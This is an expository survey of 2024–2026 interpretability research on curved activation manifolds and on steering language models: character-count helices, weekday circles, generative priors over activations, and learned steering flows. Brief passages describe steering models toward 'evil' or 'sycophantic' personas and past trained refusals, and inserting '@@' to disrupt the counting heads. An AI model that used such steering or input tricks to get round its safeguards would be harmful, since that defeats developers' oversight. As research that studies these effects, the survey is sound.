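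The team first trained probes, but these targeted quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width, and they didn't reveal the curve. The team got further with a dictionary of features, which breaks activations down into ten million learned patterns, only a few of them active at a time. Ten of the features responded to position in the line, each over its own range. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. The ranges grew wider further along the line. At most positions two features were active, one fading as the next grew, which suggested that the ten fixed directions were approximating something continuous.

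Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the layer-2 activations of all tokens at the same character count, which gave 150 mean vectors, and ran principal component analysis on them. Six components accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. Plotted in the first three, the means form a curve that resembles a helix, ordered by character count. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but spans about six linear dimensions.

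The curve runs through averages, and individual activations scatter around it. When the team trained probes to pick the right count out of 150, the typical error was 5 characters, so a single activation gives the count only roughly.

A linear probe, which reads off the position along one fixed direction, predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, but this simpler test would have missed the bends. A quantity can be read along a line even when the activations don't lie on one. On the helix $(\cos t, \sin t, t)$, for example, the third coordinate gives $t$ exactly, although the curve never runs parallel to that axis. Pushing a point along the axis would therefore move it off the helix at once.

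### Why the curve bends

On a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. If their vectors must be a distance $\delta$ apart to stand out from the noise, the vectors for 1 and 150 would be $149\delta$ apart, so either some vectors would be very long or the steps would be very small. Normalisation makes this worse because the layers receive only the direction of each vector. Along a straight line, the direction turns by less than 180 degrees in total, which is at most about 1.2 degrees per step on average.

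A curve with more bends packs more length onto the same sphere. A circle of radius 1 has length $2\pi \approx 6.28$. The five-dimensional curve

$$c(t) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\bigl(1,\ \sqrt2\cos t,\ \sqrt2\sin t,\ \sqrt2\cos 2t,\ \sqrt2\sin 2t\bigr)$$

also consists entirely of vectors of length 1, but it is $2\pi\sqrt2 \approx 8.89$ long. If we space 150 counts evenly along each, neighbours on the second curve are about 41 per cent further apart. The cost shows up in the similarity of points that are not neighbours. For two points whose parameters differ by $\Delta$, the inner product is

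$$c(t)\cdot c(t+\Delta) = \tfrac15\,(1 + 2\cos\Delta + 2\cos 2\Delta).$$

This is 1 at $\Delta = 0$, falls to 0 at 72 degrees and to about −0.25 at 108 degrees, then rises to 0.2 by 180 degrees. So two counts on opposite sides of the curve look slightly alike.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same rebound, which they call ringing, in Haiku's mean vectors, their probes and the dictionary features. They explain it with a set of vectors that each resemble their neighbours and are orthogonal to all the others. Such a set needs many dimensions, and projecting it onto the few directions with the most variance produces ringing. (The curve above is a simplified version of this, with equal weights.) They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with the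 same pattern.

The bends also let the model compare the count with the width of the line. Attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, multiply two vectors by learned matrices and take an inner product. If each quantity were a single number along one direction, the result would be little more than the product of the two numbers, which grows steadily and has no special value when the line is nearly full. In several dimensions, a matrix can rotate the curve. The team found heads that rotate it so that count $i$ lines up with a line width slightly above $i$, which makes the inner product largest when only a few characters remain. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads do this with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates the two.

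### Moving the count by hand and by text

To test whether the later layers use the curve, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the activation's components along the curve's main directions at one early layer. For comparison, they did the same to a random subspace of equal dimension. Zeroing the curve's subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

They then changed the count instead of erasing it. In their example the current line has 42 characters so far and the next word would be "aluminum". With $\mu_c$ for the mean activation at count $c$, they replaced the activation $a$ by

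$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

for a range of values of $c$, at three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens (with the count at the earlier token adjusted to match). This changed whether the model broke the line, and it was enough to change the six-dimensional part and leave everything else alone.

This edit adds a fixed vector, $\mu_c - \mu_{42}$, so it is ordinary steering in a straight line. It works because the activation starts and ends on the curve. Anyone who can write the prompt can also reach about the same activation by making the line longer, which raises the count.

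A user can probably also move the count to a wrong value. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break. The team noticed that these heads also respond to "@@", which in code diffs marks a place where a count might start afresh. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction of a new line, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Of the 180 two-character strings the team tried, most had a moderate effect, and a few, mostly from programming, had a large one. These tests measured attention and predictions but not the position on the curve, so it is only a plausible guess that the activation moved to the wrong count.

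Other models have at least some of this structure. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same line-wrapping setup to openly available models and found features with the same hill-shaped response to position. The models differed in how well they predicted line breaks, and T-Tech found that size alone did not determine this.

### A circle of weekdays and a circle of answers

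Weekdays offer a cleaner test of steering because the model's output is a day, so we can see directly which day a steered activation produces. Joshua Engels and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models arrange the days in a circle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked whether moving an activation around that circle moves the answer through the week.

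They asked Llama 3.1 8B 49 questions like "What day is four days after Monday?", combining each of the seven starting days with each offset from one to seven days. For each question, they kept the activation at the last token in layer 28, late in the network. They reduced these activations to their main principal components and averaged the ones that shared a correct answer. Their activation manifold for weekdays is a smooth closed curve (a cubic spline) through the seven averages.

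The second curve runs through the model's outputs. For each question they recorded the probability of each day and added an eighth number for all other tokens together. To measure how far apart two such lists $p$ and $q$ are, they used the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i \bigl(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\bigr)^2}.$$

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If $p$ gives Monday 0.8, Tuesday 0.1 and Sunday 0.1, and $q$ swaps the values for Monday and Tuesday, the distance is about 0.58. It uses the square roots of the probabilities as coordinates, which gives more weight to changes in rare outcomes. A rise in probability from 0 to 0.01 moves a coordinate by 0.1, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 moves it by only 0.007. The square roots also place every distribution on a sphere of radius 1, because the squared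 coordinates add up to 1, and Wurgaft and colleagues keep their fitted curve on that sphere.

This curve was also a loop with the days in order. The model puts most of the probability on one day and most of the rest on its neighbours, so the distributions for Monday and Tuesday overlap more than those for Monday and Thursday. Distances along the two loops had a correlation of 0.99. Straight-line distances between activations had a correlation of only 0.89 with distances along the output loop.

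### Across the circle or around it

A perfect circle shows what a straight path does. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are $360/7 \approx 51.4$ degrees apart. Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, or 154.3 degrees. The midpoint of the chord between them lies

$$\cos(77.1^\circ) \approx 0.22$$

from the centre, and therefore 0.78 away from the circle. Its distances to the seven days run only from 0.81 (Tuesday and Wednesday) to 1.22 (Saturday), so it hardly favours any of them. The midpoint of the arc is 0.45 from Tuesday and Wednesday and 2 from Saturday. Between neighbouring days the chord does much less harm, since its midpoint is still 0.90 from the centre.

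Wurgaft and colleagues compared the curve with the straight line in the model for all 42 ordered pairs of days. They marked 50 points along each path, substituted each for the activation in 16 of the questions and let the model finish its computation. Along the curve, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Goodfire, the company behind much of this work, shows in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* that much of the probability could go to tokens that are not days near the middle of the line.

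They measured how far each output $p$ was from the nearest point $q$ on the output loop, using the Bhattacharyya distance $-\ln\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$, and added up the 50 values for each path. The average total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across four tasks (weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages), the straight line's total was on average 2.8 times the curve's.

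The weekday totals are small per point. Dividing them by 50 gives 0.007 for the curve and 0.019 for the straight line. Undoing the logarithm gives an overlap $\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$ of about 0.99 and 0.98 respectively, where 1 means identical. Most points on the straight weekday paths must therefore have given fairly natural outputs, with the unnatural ones confined to short stretches, presumably the middles of the longer chords. For ages the same calculation gives 0.90 and 0.76, a difference that would matter in practice.

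Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation on the straight path, but on the curved path they replaced only the part in the fitted subspace of up to 64 directions and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. The straight path might do worse partly because it overwrites more. This is very unlikely for weekdays, because 49 activations vary in at most 48 directions. If the fit kept them all, everything outside the subspace was the same for every question, and both methods left it in the same state. The same reasoning applies to the 48 questions about letters. Overwriting is a more plausible explanation for ages, because the activations from 909 questions can vary in more than 64 directions.

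### The test in reverse

If the two loops correspond, it should also be possible to recover the activation curve from the outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues took 20 evenly spaced distributions along a stretch of the output loop and used an optimiser to search for activations that produce them. The search started on the straight line between the two averages and could move only within the first 32 principal components. They measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve using $R^2$, which would be 1 for a path exactly on the curve. For weekdays, $R^2$ was 0.77 for the optimised path and 0.42 for the straight line.

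| Task | Questions | Distance correlation, along curve / straight | Total departure from natural outputs, along curve / straight | Reverse test, optimised / straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 84 | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 48 | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 909 | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

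Strikingly, the optimiser bent the path towards the activation curve even though its target did not include that curve. But the test does not show that natural outputs require natural activations. A weekday distribution has only seven independent probabilities and the search covered 32 directions, so near any solution there are typically at least 25 directions in which the activation can move without changing the output. The other three tasks needed a small penalty to keep the optimiser from drifting towards unusually long vectors, which suggests that quite different activations can produce much the same answers. The $R^2$ also measures only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so it misses departures in any other direction.

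The group repeated the forward test on surfaces. They assigned unrelated words to the 25 points of a five-by-five grid and gave the model 2,048 words from a random walk on it, each word a neighbour of the one before. With enough of this text, the activations formed a curved sheet that reproduced the grid. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the predicted position up or down but hardly changed its horizontal position. Because the sheet comes from the prompt, a user who supplies such a text creates a new set of states for those words, and could in principle reach any part of it by continuing the walk.

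(An additional experiment on a small video model adds less. There Wurgaft and colleagues computed the "output" from the activation's distances to points on the fitted curve, so the agreement between the two was partly built in.)

### Beliefs about a list of numbers

Days of the week are discrete, but Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a quantity that varies almost continuously. They fed Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn at random from a normal distribution. The model has a separate token for each of these numbers, so its predictions are easy to compare with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the predictions matched the distribution well. Sarfati and colleagues call the model's implicit estimate of the distribution a belief.

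As the mean rose from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations moved along a smooth, strongly curved path. Changing the standard deviation with the mean fixed produced another such path. The researchers then tried to steer activations from a mean of 300 to 500. The straight-line method adds half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. This brought the mean to 500 but made the predicted distribution much too wide. Moving along a curve fitted through the averages raised the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

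This failure wasn't inevitable. For normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the logarithm of the probability of a number $x$ is

$$-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\mu x}{\sigma^2} + \text{const},$$

which depends on the mean $\mu$ linearly, apart from a constant that drops out when the model turns scores into probabilities. Averaging the scores for 300 and 700 therefore gives exactly the distribution with mean 500 and the original width. A model could have arranged its activations so that straight-line steering worked perfectly here. That Llama's are curved is an empirical fact about the model, and one can't infer it from the shape of the task.

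It is less clear that the wide distributions are unnatural. In another experiment, the list switched without warning from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its distribution first became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So text can also take the model through wide distributions, off the curve of constant width, as it moves from one belief to the other. It is unknown whether these wide states resemble the ones that straight-line steering produces, but both would look like departures from a curve fitted only to settled lists.

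Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes to tell the means apart, and their accuracy was 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. A probe that separated two neighbouring means did progressively worse on pairs further along the curve. Steering along the difference between the probes for means of 300 and 700 again distorted the distribution. Turning the steering direction gradually from one probe's direction to the next kept the distribution's width steady, but only between 300 and 500.

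### Steering when nobody knows the shape

All these methods need someone to put the states in order first. For "power-seeking" or "wealth-seeking" there is no agreed order and no known shape. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs only two groups of examples, one with the behaviour and one without.

The method uses polynomial kernel principal component analysis. The degree-2 version adds products of pairs of coordinates to each activation as extra coordinates, then finds the main directions in this larger space. A straight line there corresponds to a curve among the original activations. The method computes the difference between the two groups' averages in the new space, moves the current activation in that direction and approximately converts the result back. It then adds back the part of the original activation that the conversion lost. With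 degree 1, the method reduces to ordinary steering along principal components.

Raval and colleagues tested the new method on artificial data, placing two groups of points on patches of spheres in 512 dimensions and varying the curvature. On strongly curved spheres, its results stayed about three times closer to the data than those of linear steering. Both methods have a strength setting, but in one it is a distance between activations and in the other a distance in the enlarged space. Equal settings therefore need not produce equally large changes, which weakens the comparison. Raval and colleagues also report better results than linear steering on two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini, in multiple-choice tests of safety-related behaviours and for many of the emotional tones they tried in free text.

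They attribute the gains to curvature, which they measure with a distortion ratio. They train small networks (variational autoencoders) to compress activations into a few coordinates. The ratio is the length of the shortest path between two activations along the learned surface, divided by the straight-line distance between them. For four behaviours, over 500 random pairs each, the ratio was often well above 1. But they measure the path length in the units of the activations and the straight-line distance in the compressed coordinates, so a perfectly flat surface whose coordinates are stretched tenfold would have a ratio of 10. The path length also increases where the networks are uncertain. For both reasons, high ratios are weak evidence of curvature, and the steering results are a better argument for the method.

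### What may not carry over

Researchers chose the concepts behind the successes so far, such as weekdays, months and numbers, because their shapes were known, as Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge. In their language tasks the concept is also the next token, so its structure is directly visible in the outputs. They name refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as untested cases, in which the behaviour unfolds over many tokens and might involve several shapes at once or no useful one.

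A good fit is not much evidence by itself, since one could also draw a closed spline through the averages for seven kinds of animal. The evidence for the weekday circle is that the output changes smoothly from one day to the next as the activation moves between the averages. These in-between states never arise from the 49 questions, so they may lie on the activation manifold without being prompt-reachable.

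The fit also depends on the prompts. When Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to add as many as 20 days, larger additions made the model less certain and moved the activations to different circles, which together formed something like a curved cylinder. The single circle from the easier questions was one slice of this surface. Steering around a circle where the model was less certain still moved the answer through the days in order, but with the probability more spread out. These one-dimensional curves don't conflict with estimates of ten or more dimensions for activations in general, because the complete activation also varies in many other ways.

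Straight-line steering, meanwhile, often works. Goodfire grants that it succeeds when a concept lies along a straight line. *Stories in Space* (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B's expectations about a story's emotions and genre develop as it reads, and could shift them effectively with ordinary steering vectors. The side effects followed the geometry, in that steering towards sadness often raised anger as well. (Part of the dispute is over words, since some definitions of a "linear" representation allow curved arrangements, as Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* notes.)

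Even on a curve, a straight jump of the right length ends in the right place, as the character-count edits show. Errors arise when the jump is only partial or when a vector is reused from a different start. On the circle of days, the vector from Monday to Thursday moves the activation three days forward only if it starts at Monday. Adding that vector to Tuesday gives a point well outside the circle, 1.76 radii from the centre, and its direction is closer to Thursday than to Friday, the correct day. Steering in practice usually adds one fixed vector to whatever activation the prompt produces, so this error may be more common than the one Wurgaft and colleagues measured. Their straight paths always began and ended at the correct averages.

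To avoid both errors, a researcher needs to know the surface around the current activation, and existing ways to find it are laborious. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, a 2026 paper on steering without labels, points out that these methods require labelled averages and a cyclic or sequential order fixed in advance. An alternative is to train a model on unlabelled activations from ordinary text and use it to correct steered states, without fitting a curve for each concept.

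## A generative model trained on activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a network of this kind and named it the Generative Latent Prior (GLP). They ran a billion tokens of web pages through two Llama models, with about 1 and 8 billion parameters, and trained a separate GLP on each model's residual-stream activations at a middle layer. The training data consisted of one vector for every token except the marker that opens each document, with no labels or order.

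### Learning to remove noise

GLP is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. (*Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) also applies diffusion to hidden states, but in order to generate text.) Luo and colleagues first rescale every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1. They then mix a real activation $z_0$ with a vector $\epsilon$ of random numbers from a standard normal distribution:

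$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon.$$

The noise level $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives $z_t$ and $t$ and predicts $\epsilon - z_0$, the direction from the activation to the noise. Training reduces the mean squared error of this prediction.

The network can't be exactly right, because many combinations of activation and noise give the same mixture. Its best prediction is the average over those combinations, weighted by their probability, so it depends on where natural activations lie. Suppose an activation were a single number, equally likely to be 1 or −1. At $t=0.5$, a mixture of 0.25 could come from 1 with noise of −0.5, or from −1 with noise of 1.5. The first is about 2.7 times as likely because its noise is closer to zero, so the best estimate of the original activation is 0.46. If the same mixture contained less noise, the estimate would be closer to 1.

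In general, let $u(z,t)$ be the ideal prediction and $p_t$ the density of mixtures at noise level $t$. Then

$$\nabla \log p_t(z) = -\frac{z + (1-t)\,u(z,t)}{t}.$$

The left side is the direction in which the density rises fastest. At low noise levels, $p_t$ is close to the density of the activations themselves, so a network that predicts noise well has learned which way to go from any point to find more of them. To generate a new activation, one starts from pure noise and lowers $t$ in small steps. Since the prediction points towards the noise, each step goes the opposite way:

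$$z_{t'} = z_t + (t'-t)\,u(z_t,t), \qquad t' < t.$$

Principal component analysis fits a flat subspace whose number of dimensions the researcher chooses. A sparse autoencoder, the usual way to build a dictionary of features, approximates each activation as a sum of a few fixed directions. GLP assumes neither a flat subspace nor a set of fixed directions, so the region it learns can bend and vary in thickness. It doesn't return a surface or a dimension. The density fades out gradually, and "on-manifold" in this work means roughly "where GLP has learned that activations are common".

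### Correcting a steered activation

To steer with GLP, the researcher adds a steering vector to the activation, rescales the result as in training, mixes it with fresh noise at a chosen level $t$, uses GLP to remove the noise in 20 small steps, and undoes the rescaling. The language model then continues from the corrected activation. Luo and colleagues use $t=0.5$. They adapted the procedure from image editing, where it turns a crude collage into a realistic picture.

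A simple case shows what survives. Suppose natural activations vary independently along each direction, with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, and the denoiser is perfect. Denoising from level $t$ then multiplies the mixture by $s/\sqrt{(1-t)^2s^2+t^2}$, so the fraction of an edit that remains, on average, is

$$\frac{(1-t)\,s}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2 s^2 + t^2}}.$$

| Natural spread $s$ along the direction of the edit | Kept at $t=0.1$ | Kept at $t=0.5$ | Kept at $t=0.9$ |
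|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 99.5% | 74% |
| 1 | 99% | 71% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 10% | 1% |

At $t=0.5$, an edit survives along directions in which activations vary a lot and nearly disappears along directions in which they hardly vary, which is why the procedure works as a correction. As $t$ approaches 1, the result becomes a fresh sample, independent of both the edit and the prompt.

Denoising removes some of the prompt's own information in the same way. Along a direction with a spread of 0.1, denoising from $t=0.5$ replaces almost all of the activation's original value with a random value of typical size. This calculation assumes that activations are normally distributed, which real ones are not, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge the loss of information and suggest that a future version of the model could also receive the clean activation.

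### Checking the samples

Nobody can look at an activation and see whether it is realistic, so Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones. Their main measure was the Fréchet distance,

$$\|m_1-m_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $m_1, m_2$ are the means of the two samples and $C_1, C_2$ their covariance matrices. For Llama 1B, the largest GLP scored 0.53. Two samples of real activations were 0.22 apart, and a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of real activations scored 1.99. For Llama 8B the result was less good: 5.93 for GLP, 6.91 for the autoencoder and 2.60 between real samples.

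The Fréchet distance uses only means and covariances. A normal distribution with the right mean and covariance would score as well as a perfect copy, even though it has no curvature. The low scores therefore don't show that GLP has learned a curved set. Luo and colleagues also plotted real and generated activations along the first two principal components. The generated activations looked almost the same as the real ones after 20 denoising steps, but so did the autoencoder's reconstructions.

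A more demanding check measures the effect on the language model's predictions. Luo and colleagues mixed real activations half and half with noise, denoised them with GLP and put them back at every ordinary token of a text. Llama 8B's prediction loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the autoencoder's reconstructions. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, these increases raise perplexity by about 5 and 22 per cent. GLP thus preserves most of the information that the later layers use, at least on ordinary web text.

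### More compute, better corrections

For Llama 1B, the team trained GLPs with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters. The largest has about three times as many parameters as the language model that it describes, and it describes only one layer. (The longest training run still took less than six days on a single graphics processor.) With $C$ for the number of arithmetic operations in training, the prediction error followed

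$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\,C^{-0.169}.$$

A network that always output zero would have an error of 2. The fitted floor of 0.52 is above zero because a mixture never fully determines the noise in it. The formula gives an error of about 0.76 for the largest GLP, so there is room for improvement, but halving the remaining distance to the floor takes sixty times as much compute.

GLPs with lower error also corrected steered activations better, and their internal units made better probes. On 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with Llama 8B, the best single unit in GLP had an average AUC of 0.87 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.82 for the best neuron in the language model. When the probes used all units at once, both reached 0.94. GLP therefore seems to concentrate information in single units without adding any.

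### Fluency and the intended concept

Stronger steering usually expresses the concept more clearly but makes the text less fluent. Luo and colleagues varied the strength with and without the correction in three settings: 500 random features from an autoencoder, three personality traits (evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination), and positive or negative sentiment. In all three, the corrected outputs achieved a better combination of the two scores. Most of these results are curves, but for some pairs of settings with similar fluency they give the strengths:

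| Steering target in Llama 8B | Strength without GLP | Strength with GLP | Fluency without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 / 2.6 (lower is better) |
| "Evil" persona | 2.0 | 3.0 | 34 / 34 out of 100 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.56 / 0.65 out of 2 |

(Strengths for sentiment and features are multiples of the average activation length, while those for the persona multiply a persona vector.)

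The correction removes part of the steering push, so tolerating a higher strength isn't a gain by itself. The higher concept scores at equal fluency are better evidence that the correction helps. The fluency scores in the table are low, and Luo and colleagues report that GLP helps most when the steering vector is longer than the average activation. So the correction mainly helps when steering is already strong enough to damage the text.

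The sentiment test may understate the benefit of correction. It measured fluency by the probability the language model assigned to the text, and repetitive text gets a high probability. One uncorrected output repeated "I was a very good student" until it reached the length limit, while the corrected output, at the same average fluency score, was a normal sentence about a girl in a story.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the learned distribution. Luo and colleagues compared each steering method with its own corrected version, but not with a simpler correction, such as shrinking the edit along directions of low natural variance. As the simple case above shows, that would make part of the same correction. The better results from better-trained GLPs suggest that finer structure matters too. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) says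 only that steering loses fluency "possibly" because activations leave the natural manifold. The paper's own transformer, in which later layers keep only the largest entries of a sparse code, lost fluency more slowly under steering than an ordinary one, even though it used no generative model.

### Learning a path for the activation

GLP takes a steered activation and repairs it. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a network to do the steering itself. Their method, FLAS (Flow-based Activation Steering), computes a velocity $v(h,t,c)$ from the current activation $h$, a time $t$ and a written description $c$ of the concept. The steered activation is the end of the resulting path,

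$$h' = h_0 + \int_0^T v(h_t,t,c)\,dt,$$

which FLAS approximates in three steps. A larger $T$ gives stronger steering. With a constant velocity, the formula reduces to adding a fixed vector.

The main difference from GLP is the training objective. Jin and colleagues collect responses that express each concept and train the velocity so that the frozen language model assigns those responses high probability. An extra penalty keeps the velocities for different concepts apart. The training does not penalize unnatural activations as long as the model produces the right text.

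The AxBench benchmark uses a judge model to mark each output from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 100 concepts that FLAS had not seen in training, FLAS scored 1.015. The best earlier steering method for unseen concepts scored 0.608, and asking for the concept in a prompt scored 0.762. On Gemma 2 9B, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091. This difference of 0.022 is weak evidence that FLAS is better than prompting on the larger model, because different draws of 100 concepts moved the smaller model's score by up to 0.038 either way, and the prompting figures come from an earlier paper with its own selection of concepts. FLAS also made generation 39 to 52 per cent slower.

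The learned paths are curved. In a version with ten steps, the late steps pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity above 0.7), but early and late steps had a similarity below 0.25. With only one step, the score on Gemma 2 2B fell from 1.015 to 0.837. Jin and colleagues conclude that earlier ideas about the geometry of activations may be incomplete. But only the end of the path reaches the next layer, and training doesn't tie the rest to natural activations. The bends show how the network arrives at its edit, but they are weaker evidence about the shape of natural activations than the curves Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to single concepts.

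*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines elements of both approaches. It trains a diffusion-style model on activations, as GLP does, but also gives the model a description of the text's behaviour, such as "Be helpful". To edit an activation, it runs the generation process partway backwards under a description of the current behaviour, then forwards under a description of the desired one. It adds no fresh noise, so if the two descriptions are the same, the activation should return to where it started, apart from numerical error. Going further back preserves less of the original activation, and the paper goes halfway for personality traits but only a tenth of the way for formatting and wording constraints.

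UniSteer had the highest trait scores on all three models tested. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it scored 77.7 out of 100, against 54.7 for the best alternative. On Qwen2.5-7B the lead was only 81.8 to 80.7. These scores are averages that exclude incoherent responses. On instructions with up to five constraints, UniSteer did no better on the 7B model than leaving the activations unchanged (21.49 per cent satisfied in both cases).

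Training UniSteer on natural activations doesn't guarantee natural results, because it also uses guidance. This common technique takes the difference between the velocities with and without the description and multiplies it by a factor. A factor of 1 follows the learned distribution, and higher factors exaggerate the effect of the description. For steering towards individual concepts, Shi and colleagues searched over factors from 50 to 70.

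### One token at a time

GLP models each activation separately, so it learns which vectors are common at a single token but not which ones occur together in a text. Suppose each activation were a single number and every text had two tokens, whose activations were either both 1 or both −1. A model of single tokens would learn that 1 and −1 are equally common, but would not rule out 1 followed by −1, which never happens.

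This matters because later layers compare activations across positions. A corrected activation may be ordinary for some token in some text and still not fit the current word or the sentence before it, because GLP has no information about either. GLP also draws new noise at each token, so a feature that should stay constant, such as the tone of a speech, could vary slightly from word to word.

On ordinary text, replacing every token's activation raised the loss by only 0.051. But those activations fitted together to begin with, and half of each remained in the mixture. Strongly steered activations fit together less well from the start. FLAS does let its network use earlier tokens, and without this its score fell from 1.015 to 0.969, a small but statistically significant drop. Its edits also differed considerably between tokens, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29, compared with 1 for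 a fixed steering vector.

### Common, rare and reachable activations

A corrected activation can be typical even if no prompt produces it. Prompts can reach only finitely many activations, whereas GLP adds continuous noise, so the chance that its output exactly matches a reachable activation is zero if we ignore rounding. Mishra and colleagues prove a related result for ordinary steering vectors. The output may lie close to a reachable activation, but the training objective doesn't measure this. Some papers nevertheless treat typical and reachable activations as the same. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) found that steering made text less predictable in 9 of 12 settings, and suggests that a likely cause is activations leaving the "natural data manifold reachable by prompting".

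Real activations can also count as unusual. Inputs to Llama models normally begin with the same marker, whose activation is always the same because nothing precedes it. This activation is one of the model's most common, but Luo and colleagues left it out of GLP's training data. Their reconstruction test shows a less extreme case. When they applied the GLP trained on the base version of Llama 8B to the version trained to follow instructions, the added loss rose from 0.051 to 0.086. Those activations were just as real, but their distribution was slightly different from the one GLP had learned.

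Denoising can remove the effect of a rare prompt, just as it can remove the effect of a steering vector. If the prompt moves an activation by 1 along a direction in which ordinary activations vary by 0.1, denoising from $t=0.5$ removes about 90 per cent of the shift. That might be welcome if the prompt is an attack, but it would also erase the evidence needed to study the attack.

High density isn't a reliable sign that an activation is natural either. In a standard normal distribution with 4,096 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but virtually all samples are about 64 units away from it. *FlowGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on energy systems, notes that generative models can even assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to their training data. GLP avoids part of this problem because it draws samples instead of searching for the point of highest density.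 The problem is more relevant to using GLP as a detector, which Luo and colleagues propose as future work. They would treat high prediction error as the sign of an unusual activation.

The most direct test of the correction's effects comes from biology. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, trained GLPs on activations from ESM-2, a model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. They steered a small version of ESM-2 towards properties such as electric charge, with and without the correction, rewriting a tenth of each protein in each of 30 rounds. On a single steered activation, the correction brought GLP's prediction error back to normal. It also made steering more effective in both directions, but it shifted the measured properties even when applied to natural, unsteered activations.

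Hinjos and Urcelay then fed the finished proteins back into the unmodified model and measured the new activations. The corrected runs yielded activations no more typical than the uncorrected runs did, and their proteins were no more likely to fold well. The researchers attribute this to the repeated rewriting, not GLP, and a language model that writes each word once might do better. GLP rated these final activations as unusual, but they are reachable by definition because an actual sequence produced them. The corrected activations during the runs were typical, although the unmodified model had not computed them from any sequence.

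## Steered activations that no prompt reproduces

Mishra and colleagues prove that adding a steering vector to a model's activations produces, with probability one, activations that no prompt can exactly reproduce in the unmodified model. Safety researchers often steer a model into doing something its developers trained it to refuse, and take the ease of this as a sign that a user could achieve the same with a prompt. If no prompt leads to the steered activations, a steering experiment alone is not enough to support that inference.

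The proof extends Nikolaou and colleagues' finding that different prompts almost surely give different activations, and it uses the same piece of mathematics.

### Why collisions have zero volume

Take two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and treat the model's weights $\Theta$ as the variable. The squared distance between the two activations,

$$h(\Theta) = \|r(s;\Theta) - r(s';\Theta)\|^2,$$

is zero exactly where the prompts collide. This function is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its Taylor series. The operations in a language model (sums, products, exponentials, division by positive numbers and the usual smooth non-linear functions) all have this property, and combining them preserves it.

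An analytic function that is zero on a whole region is zero everywhere. In one variable, suppose that $f(a)=0$ and that the first non-zero term of the Taylor series at $a$ has degree $m$. Then $f(x) = (x-a)^m g(x)$ with $g(a) \neq 0$. Since $g$ is continuous, it is non-zero near $a$, so $f$ has no other zero there. The zeros are therefore isolated points, with a total length of zero. If every term at $a$ were zero, $f$ would be zero on an interval around $a$, and repeating the argument at the ends of the interval would extend this to the whole line.

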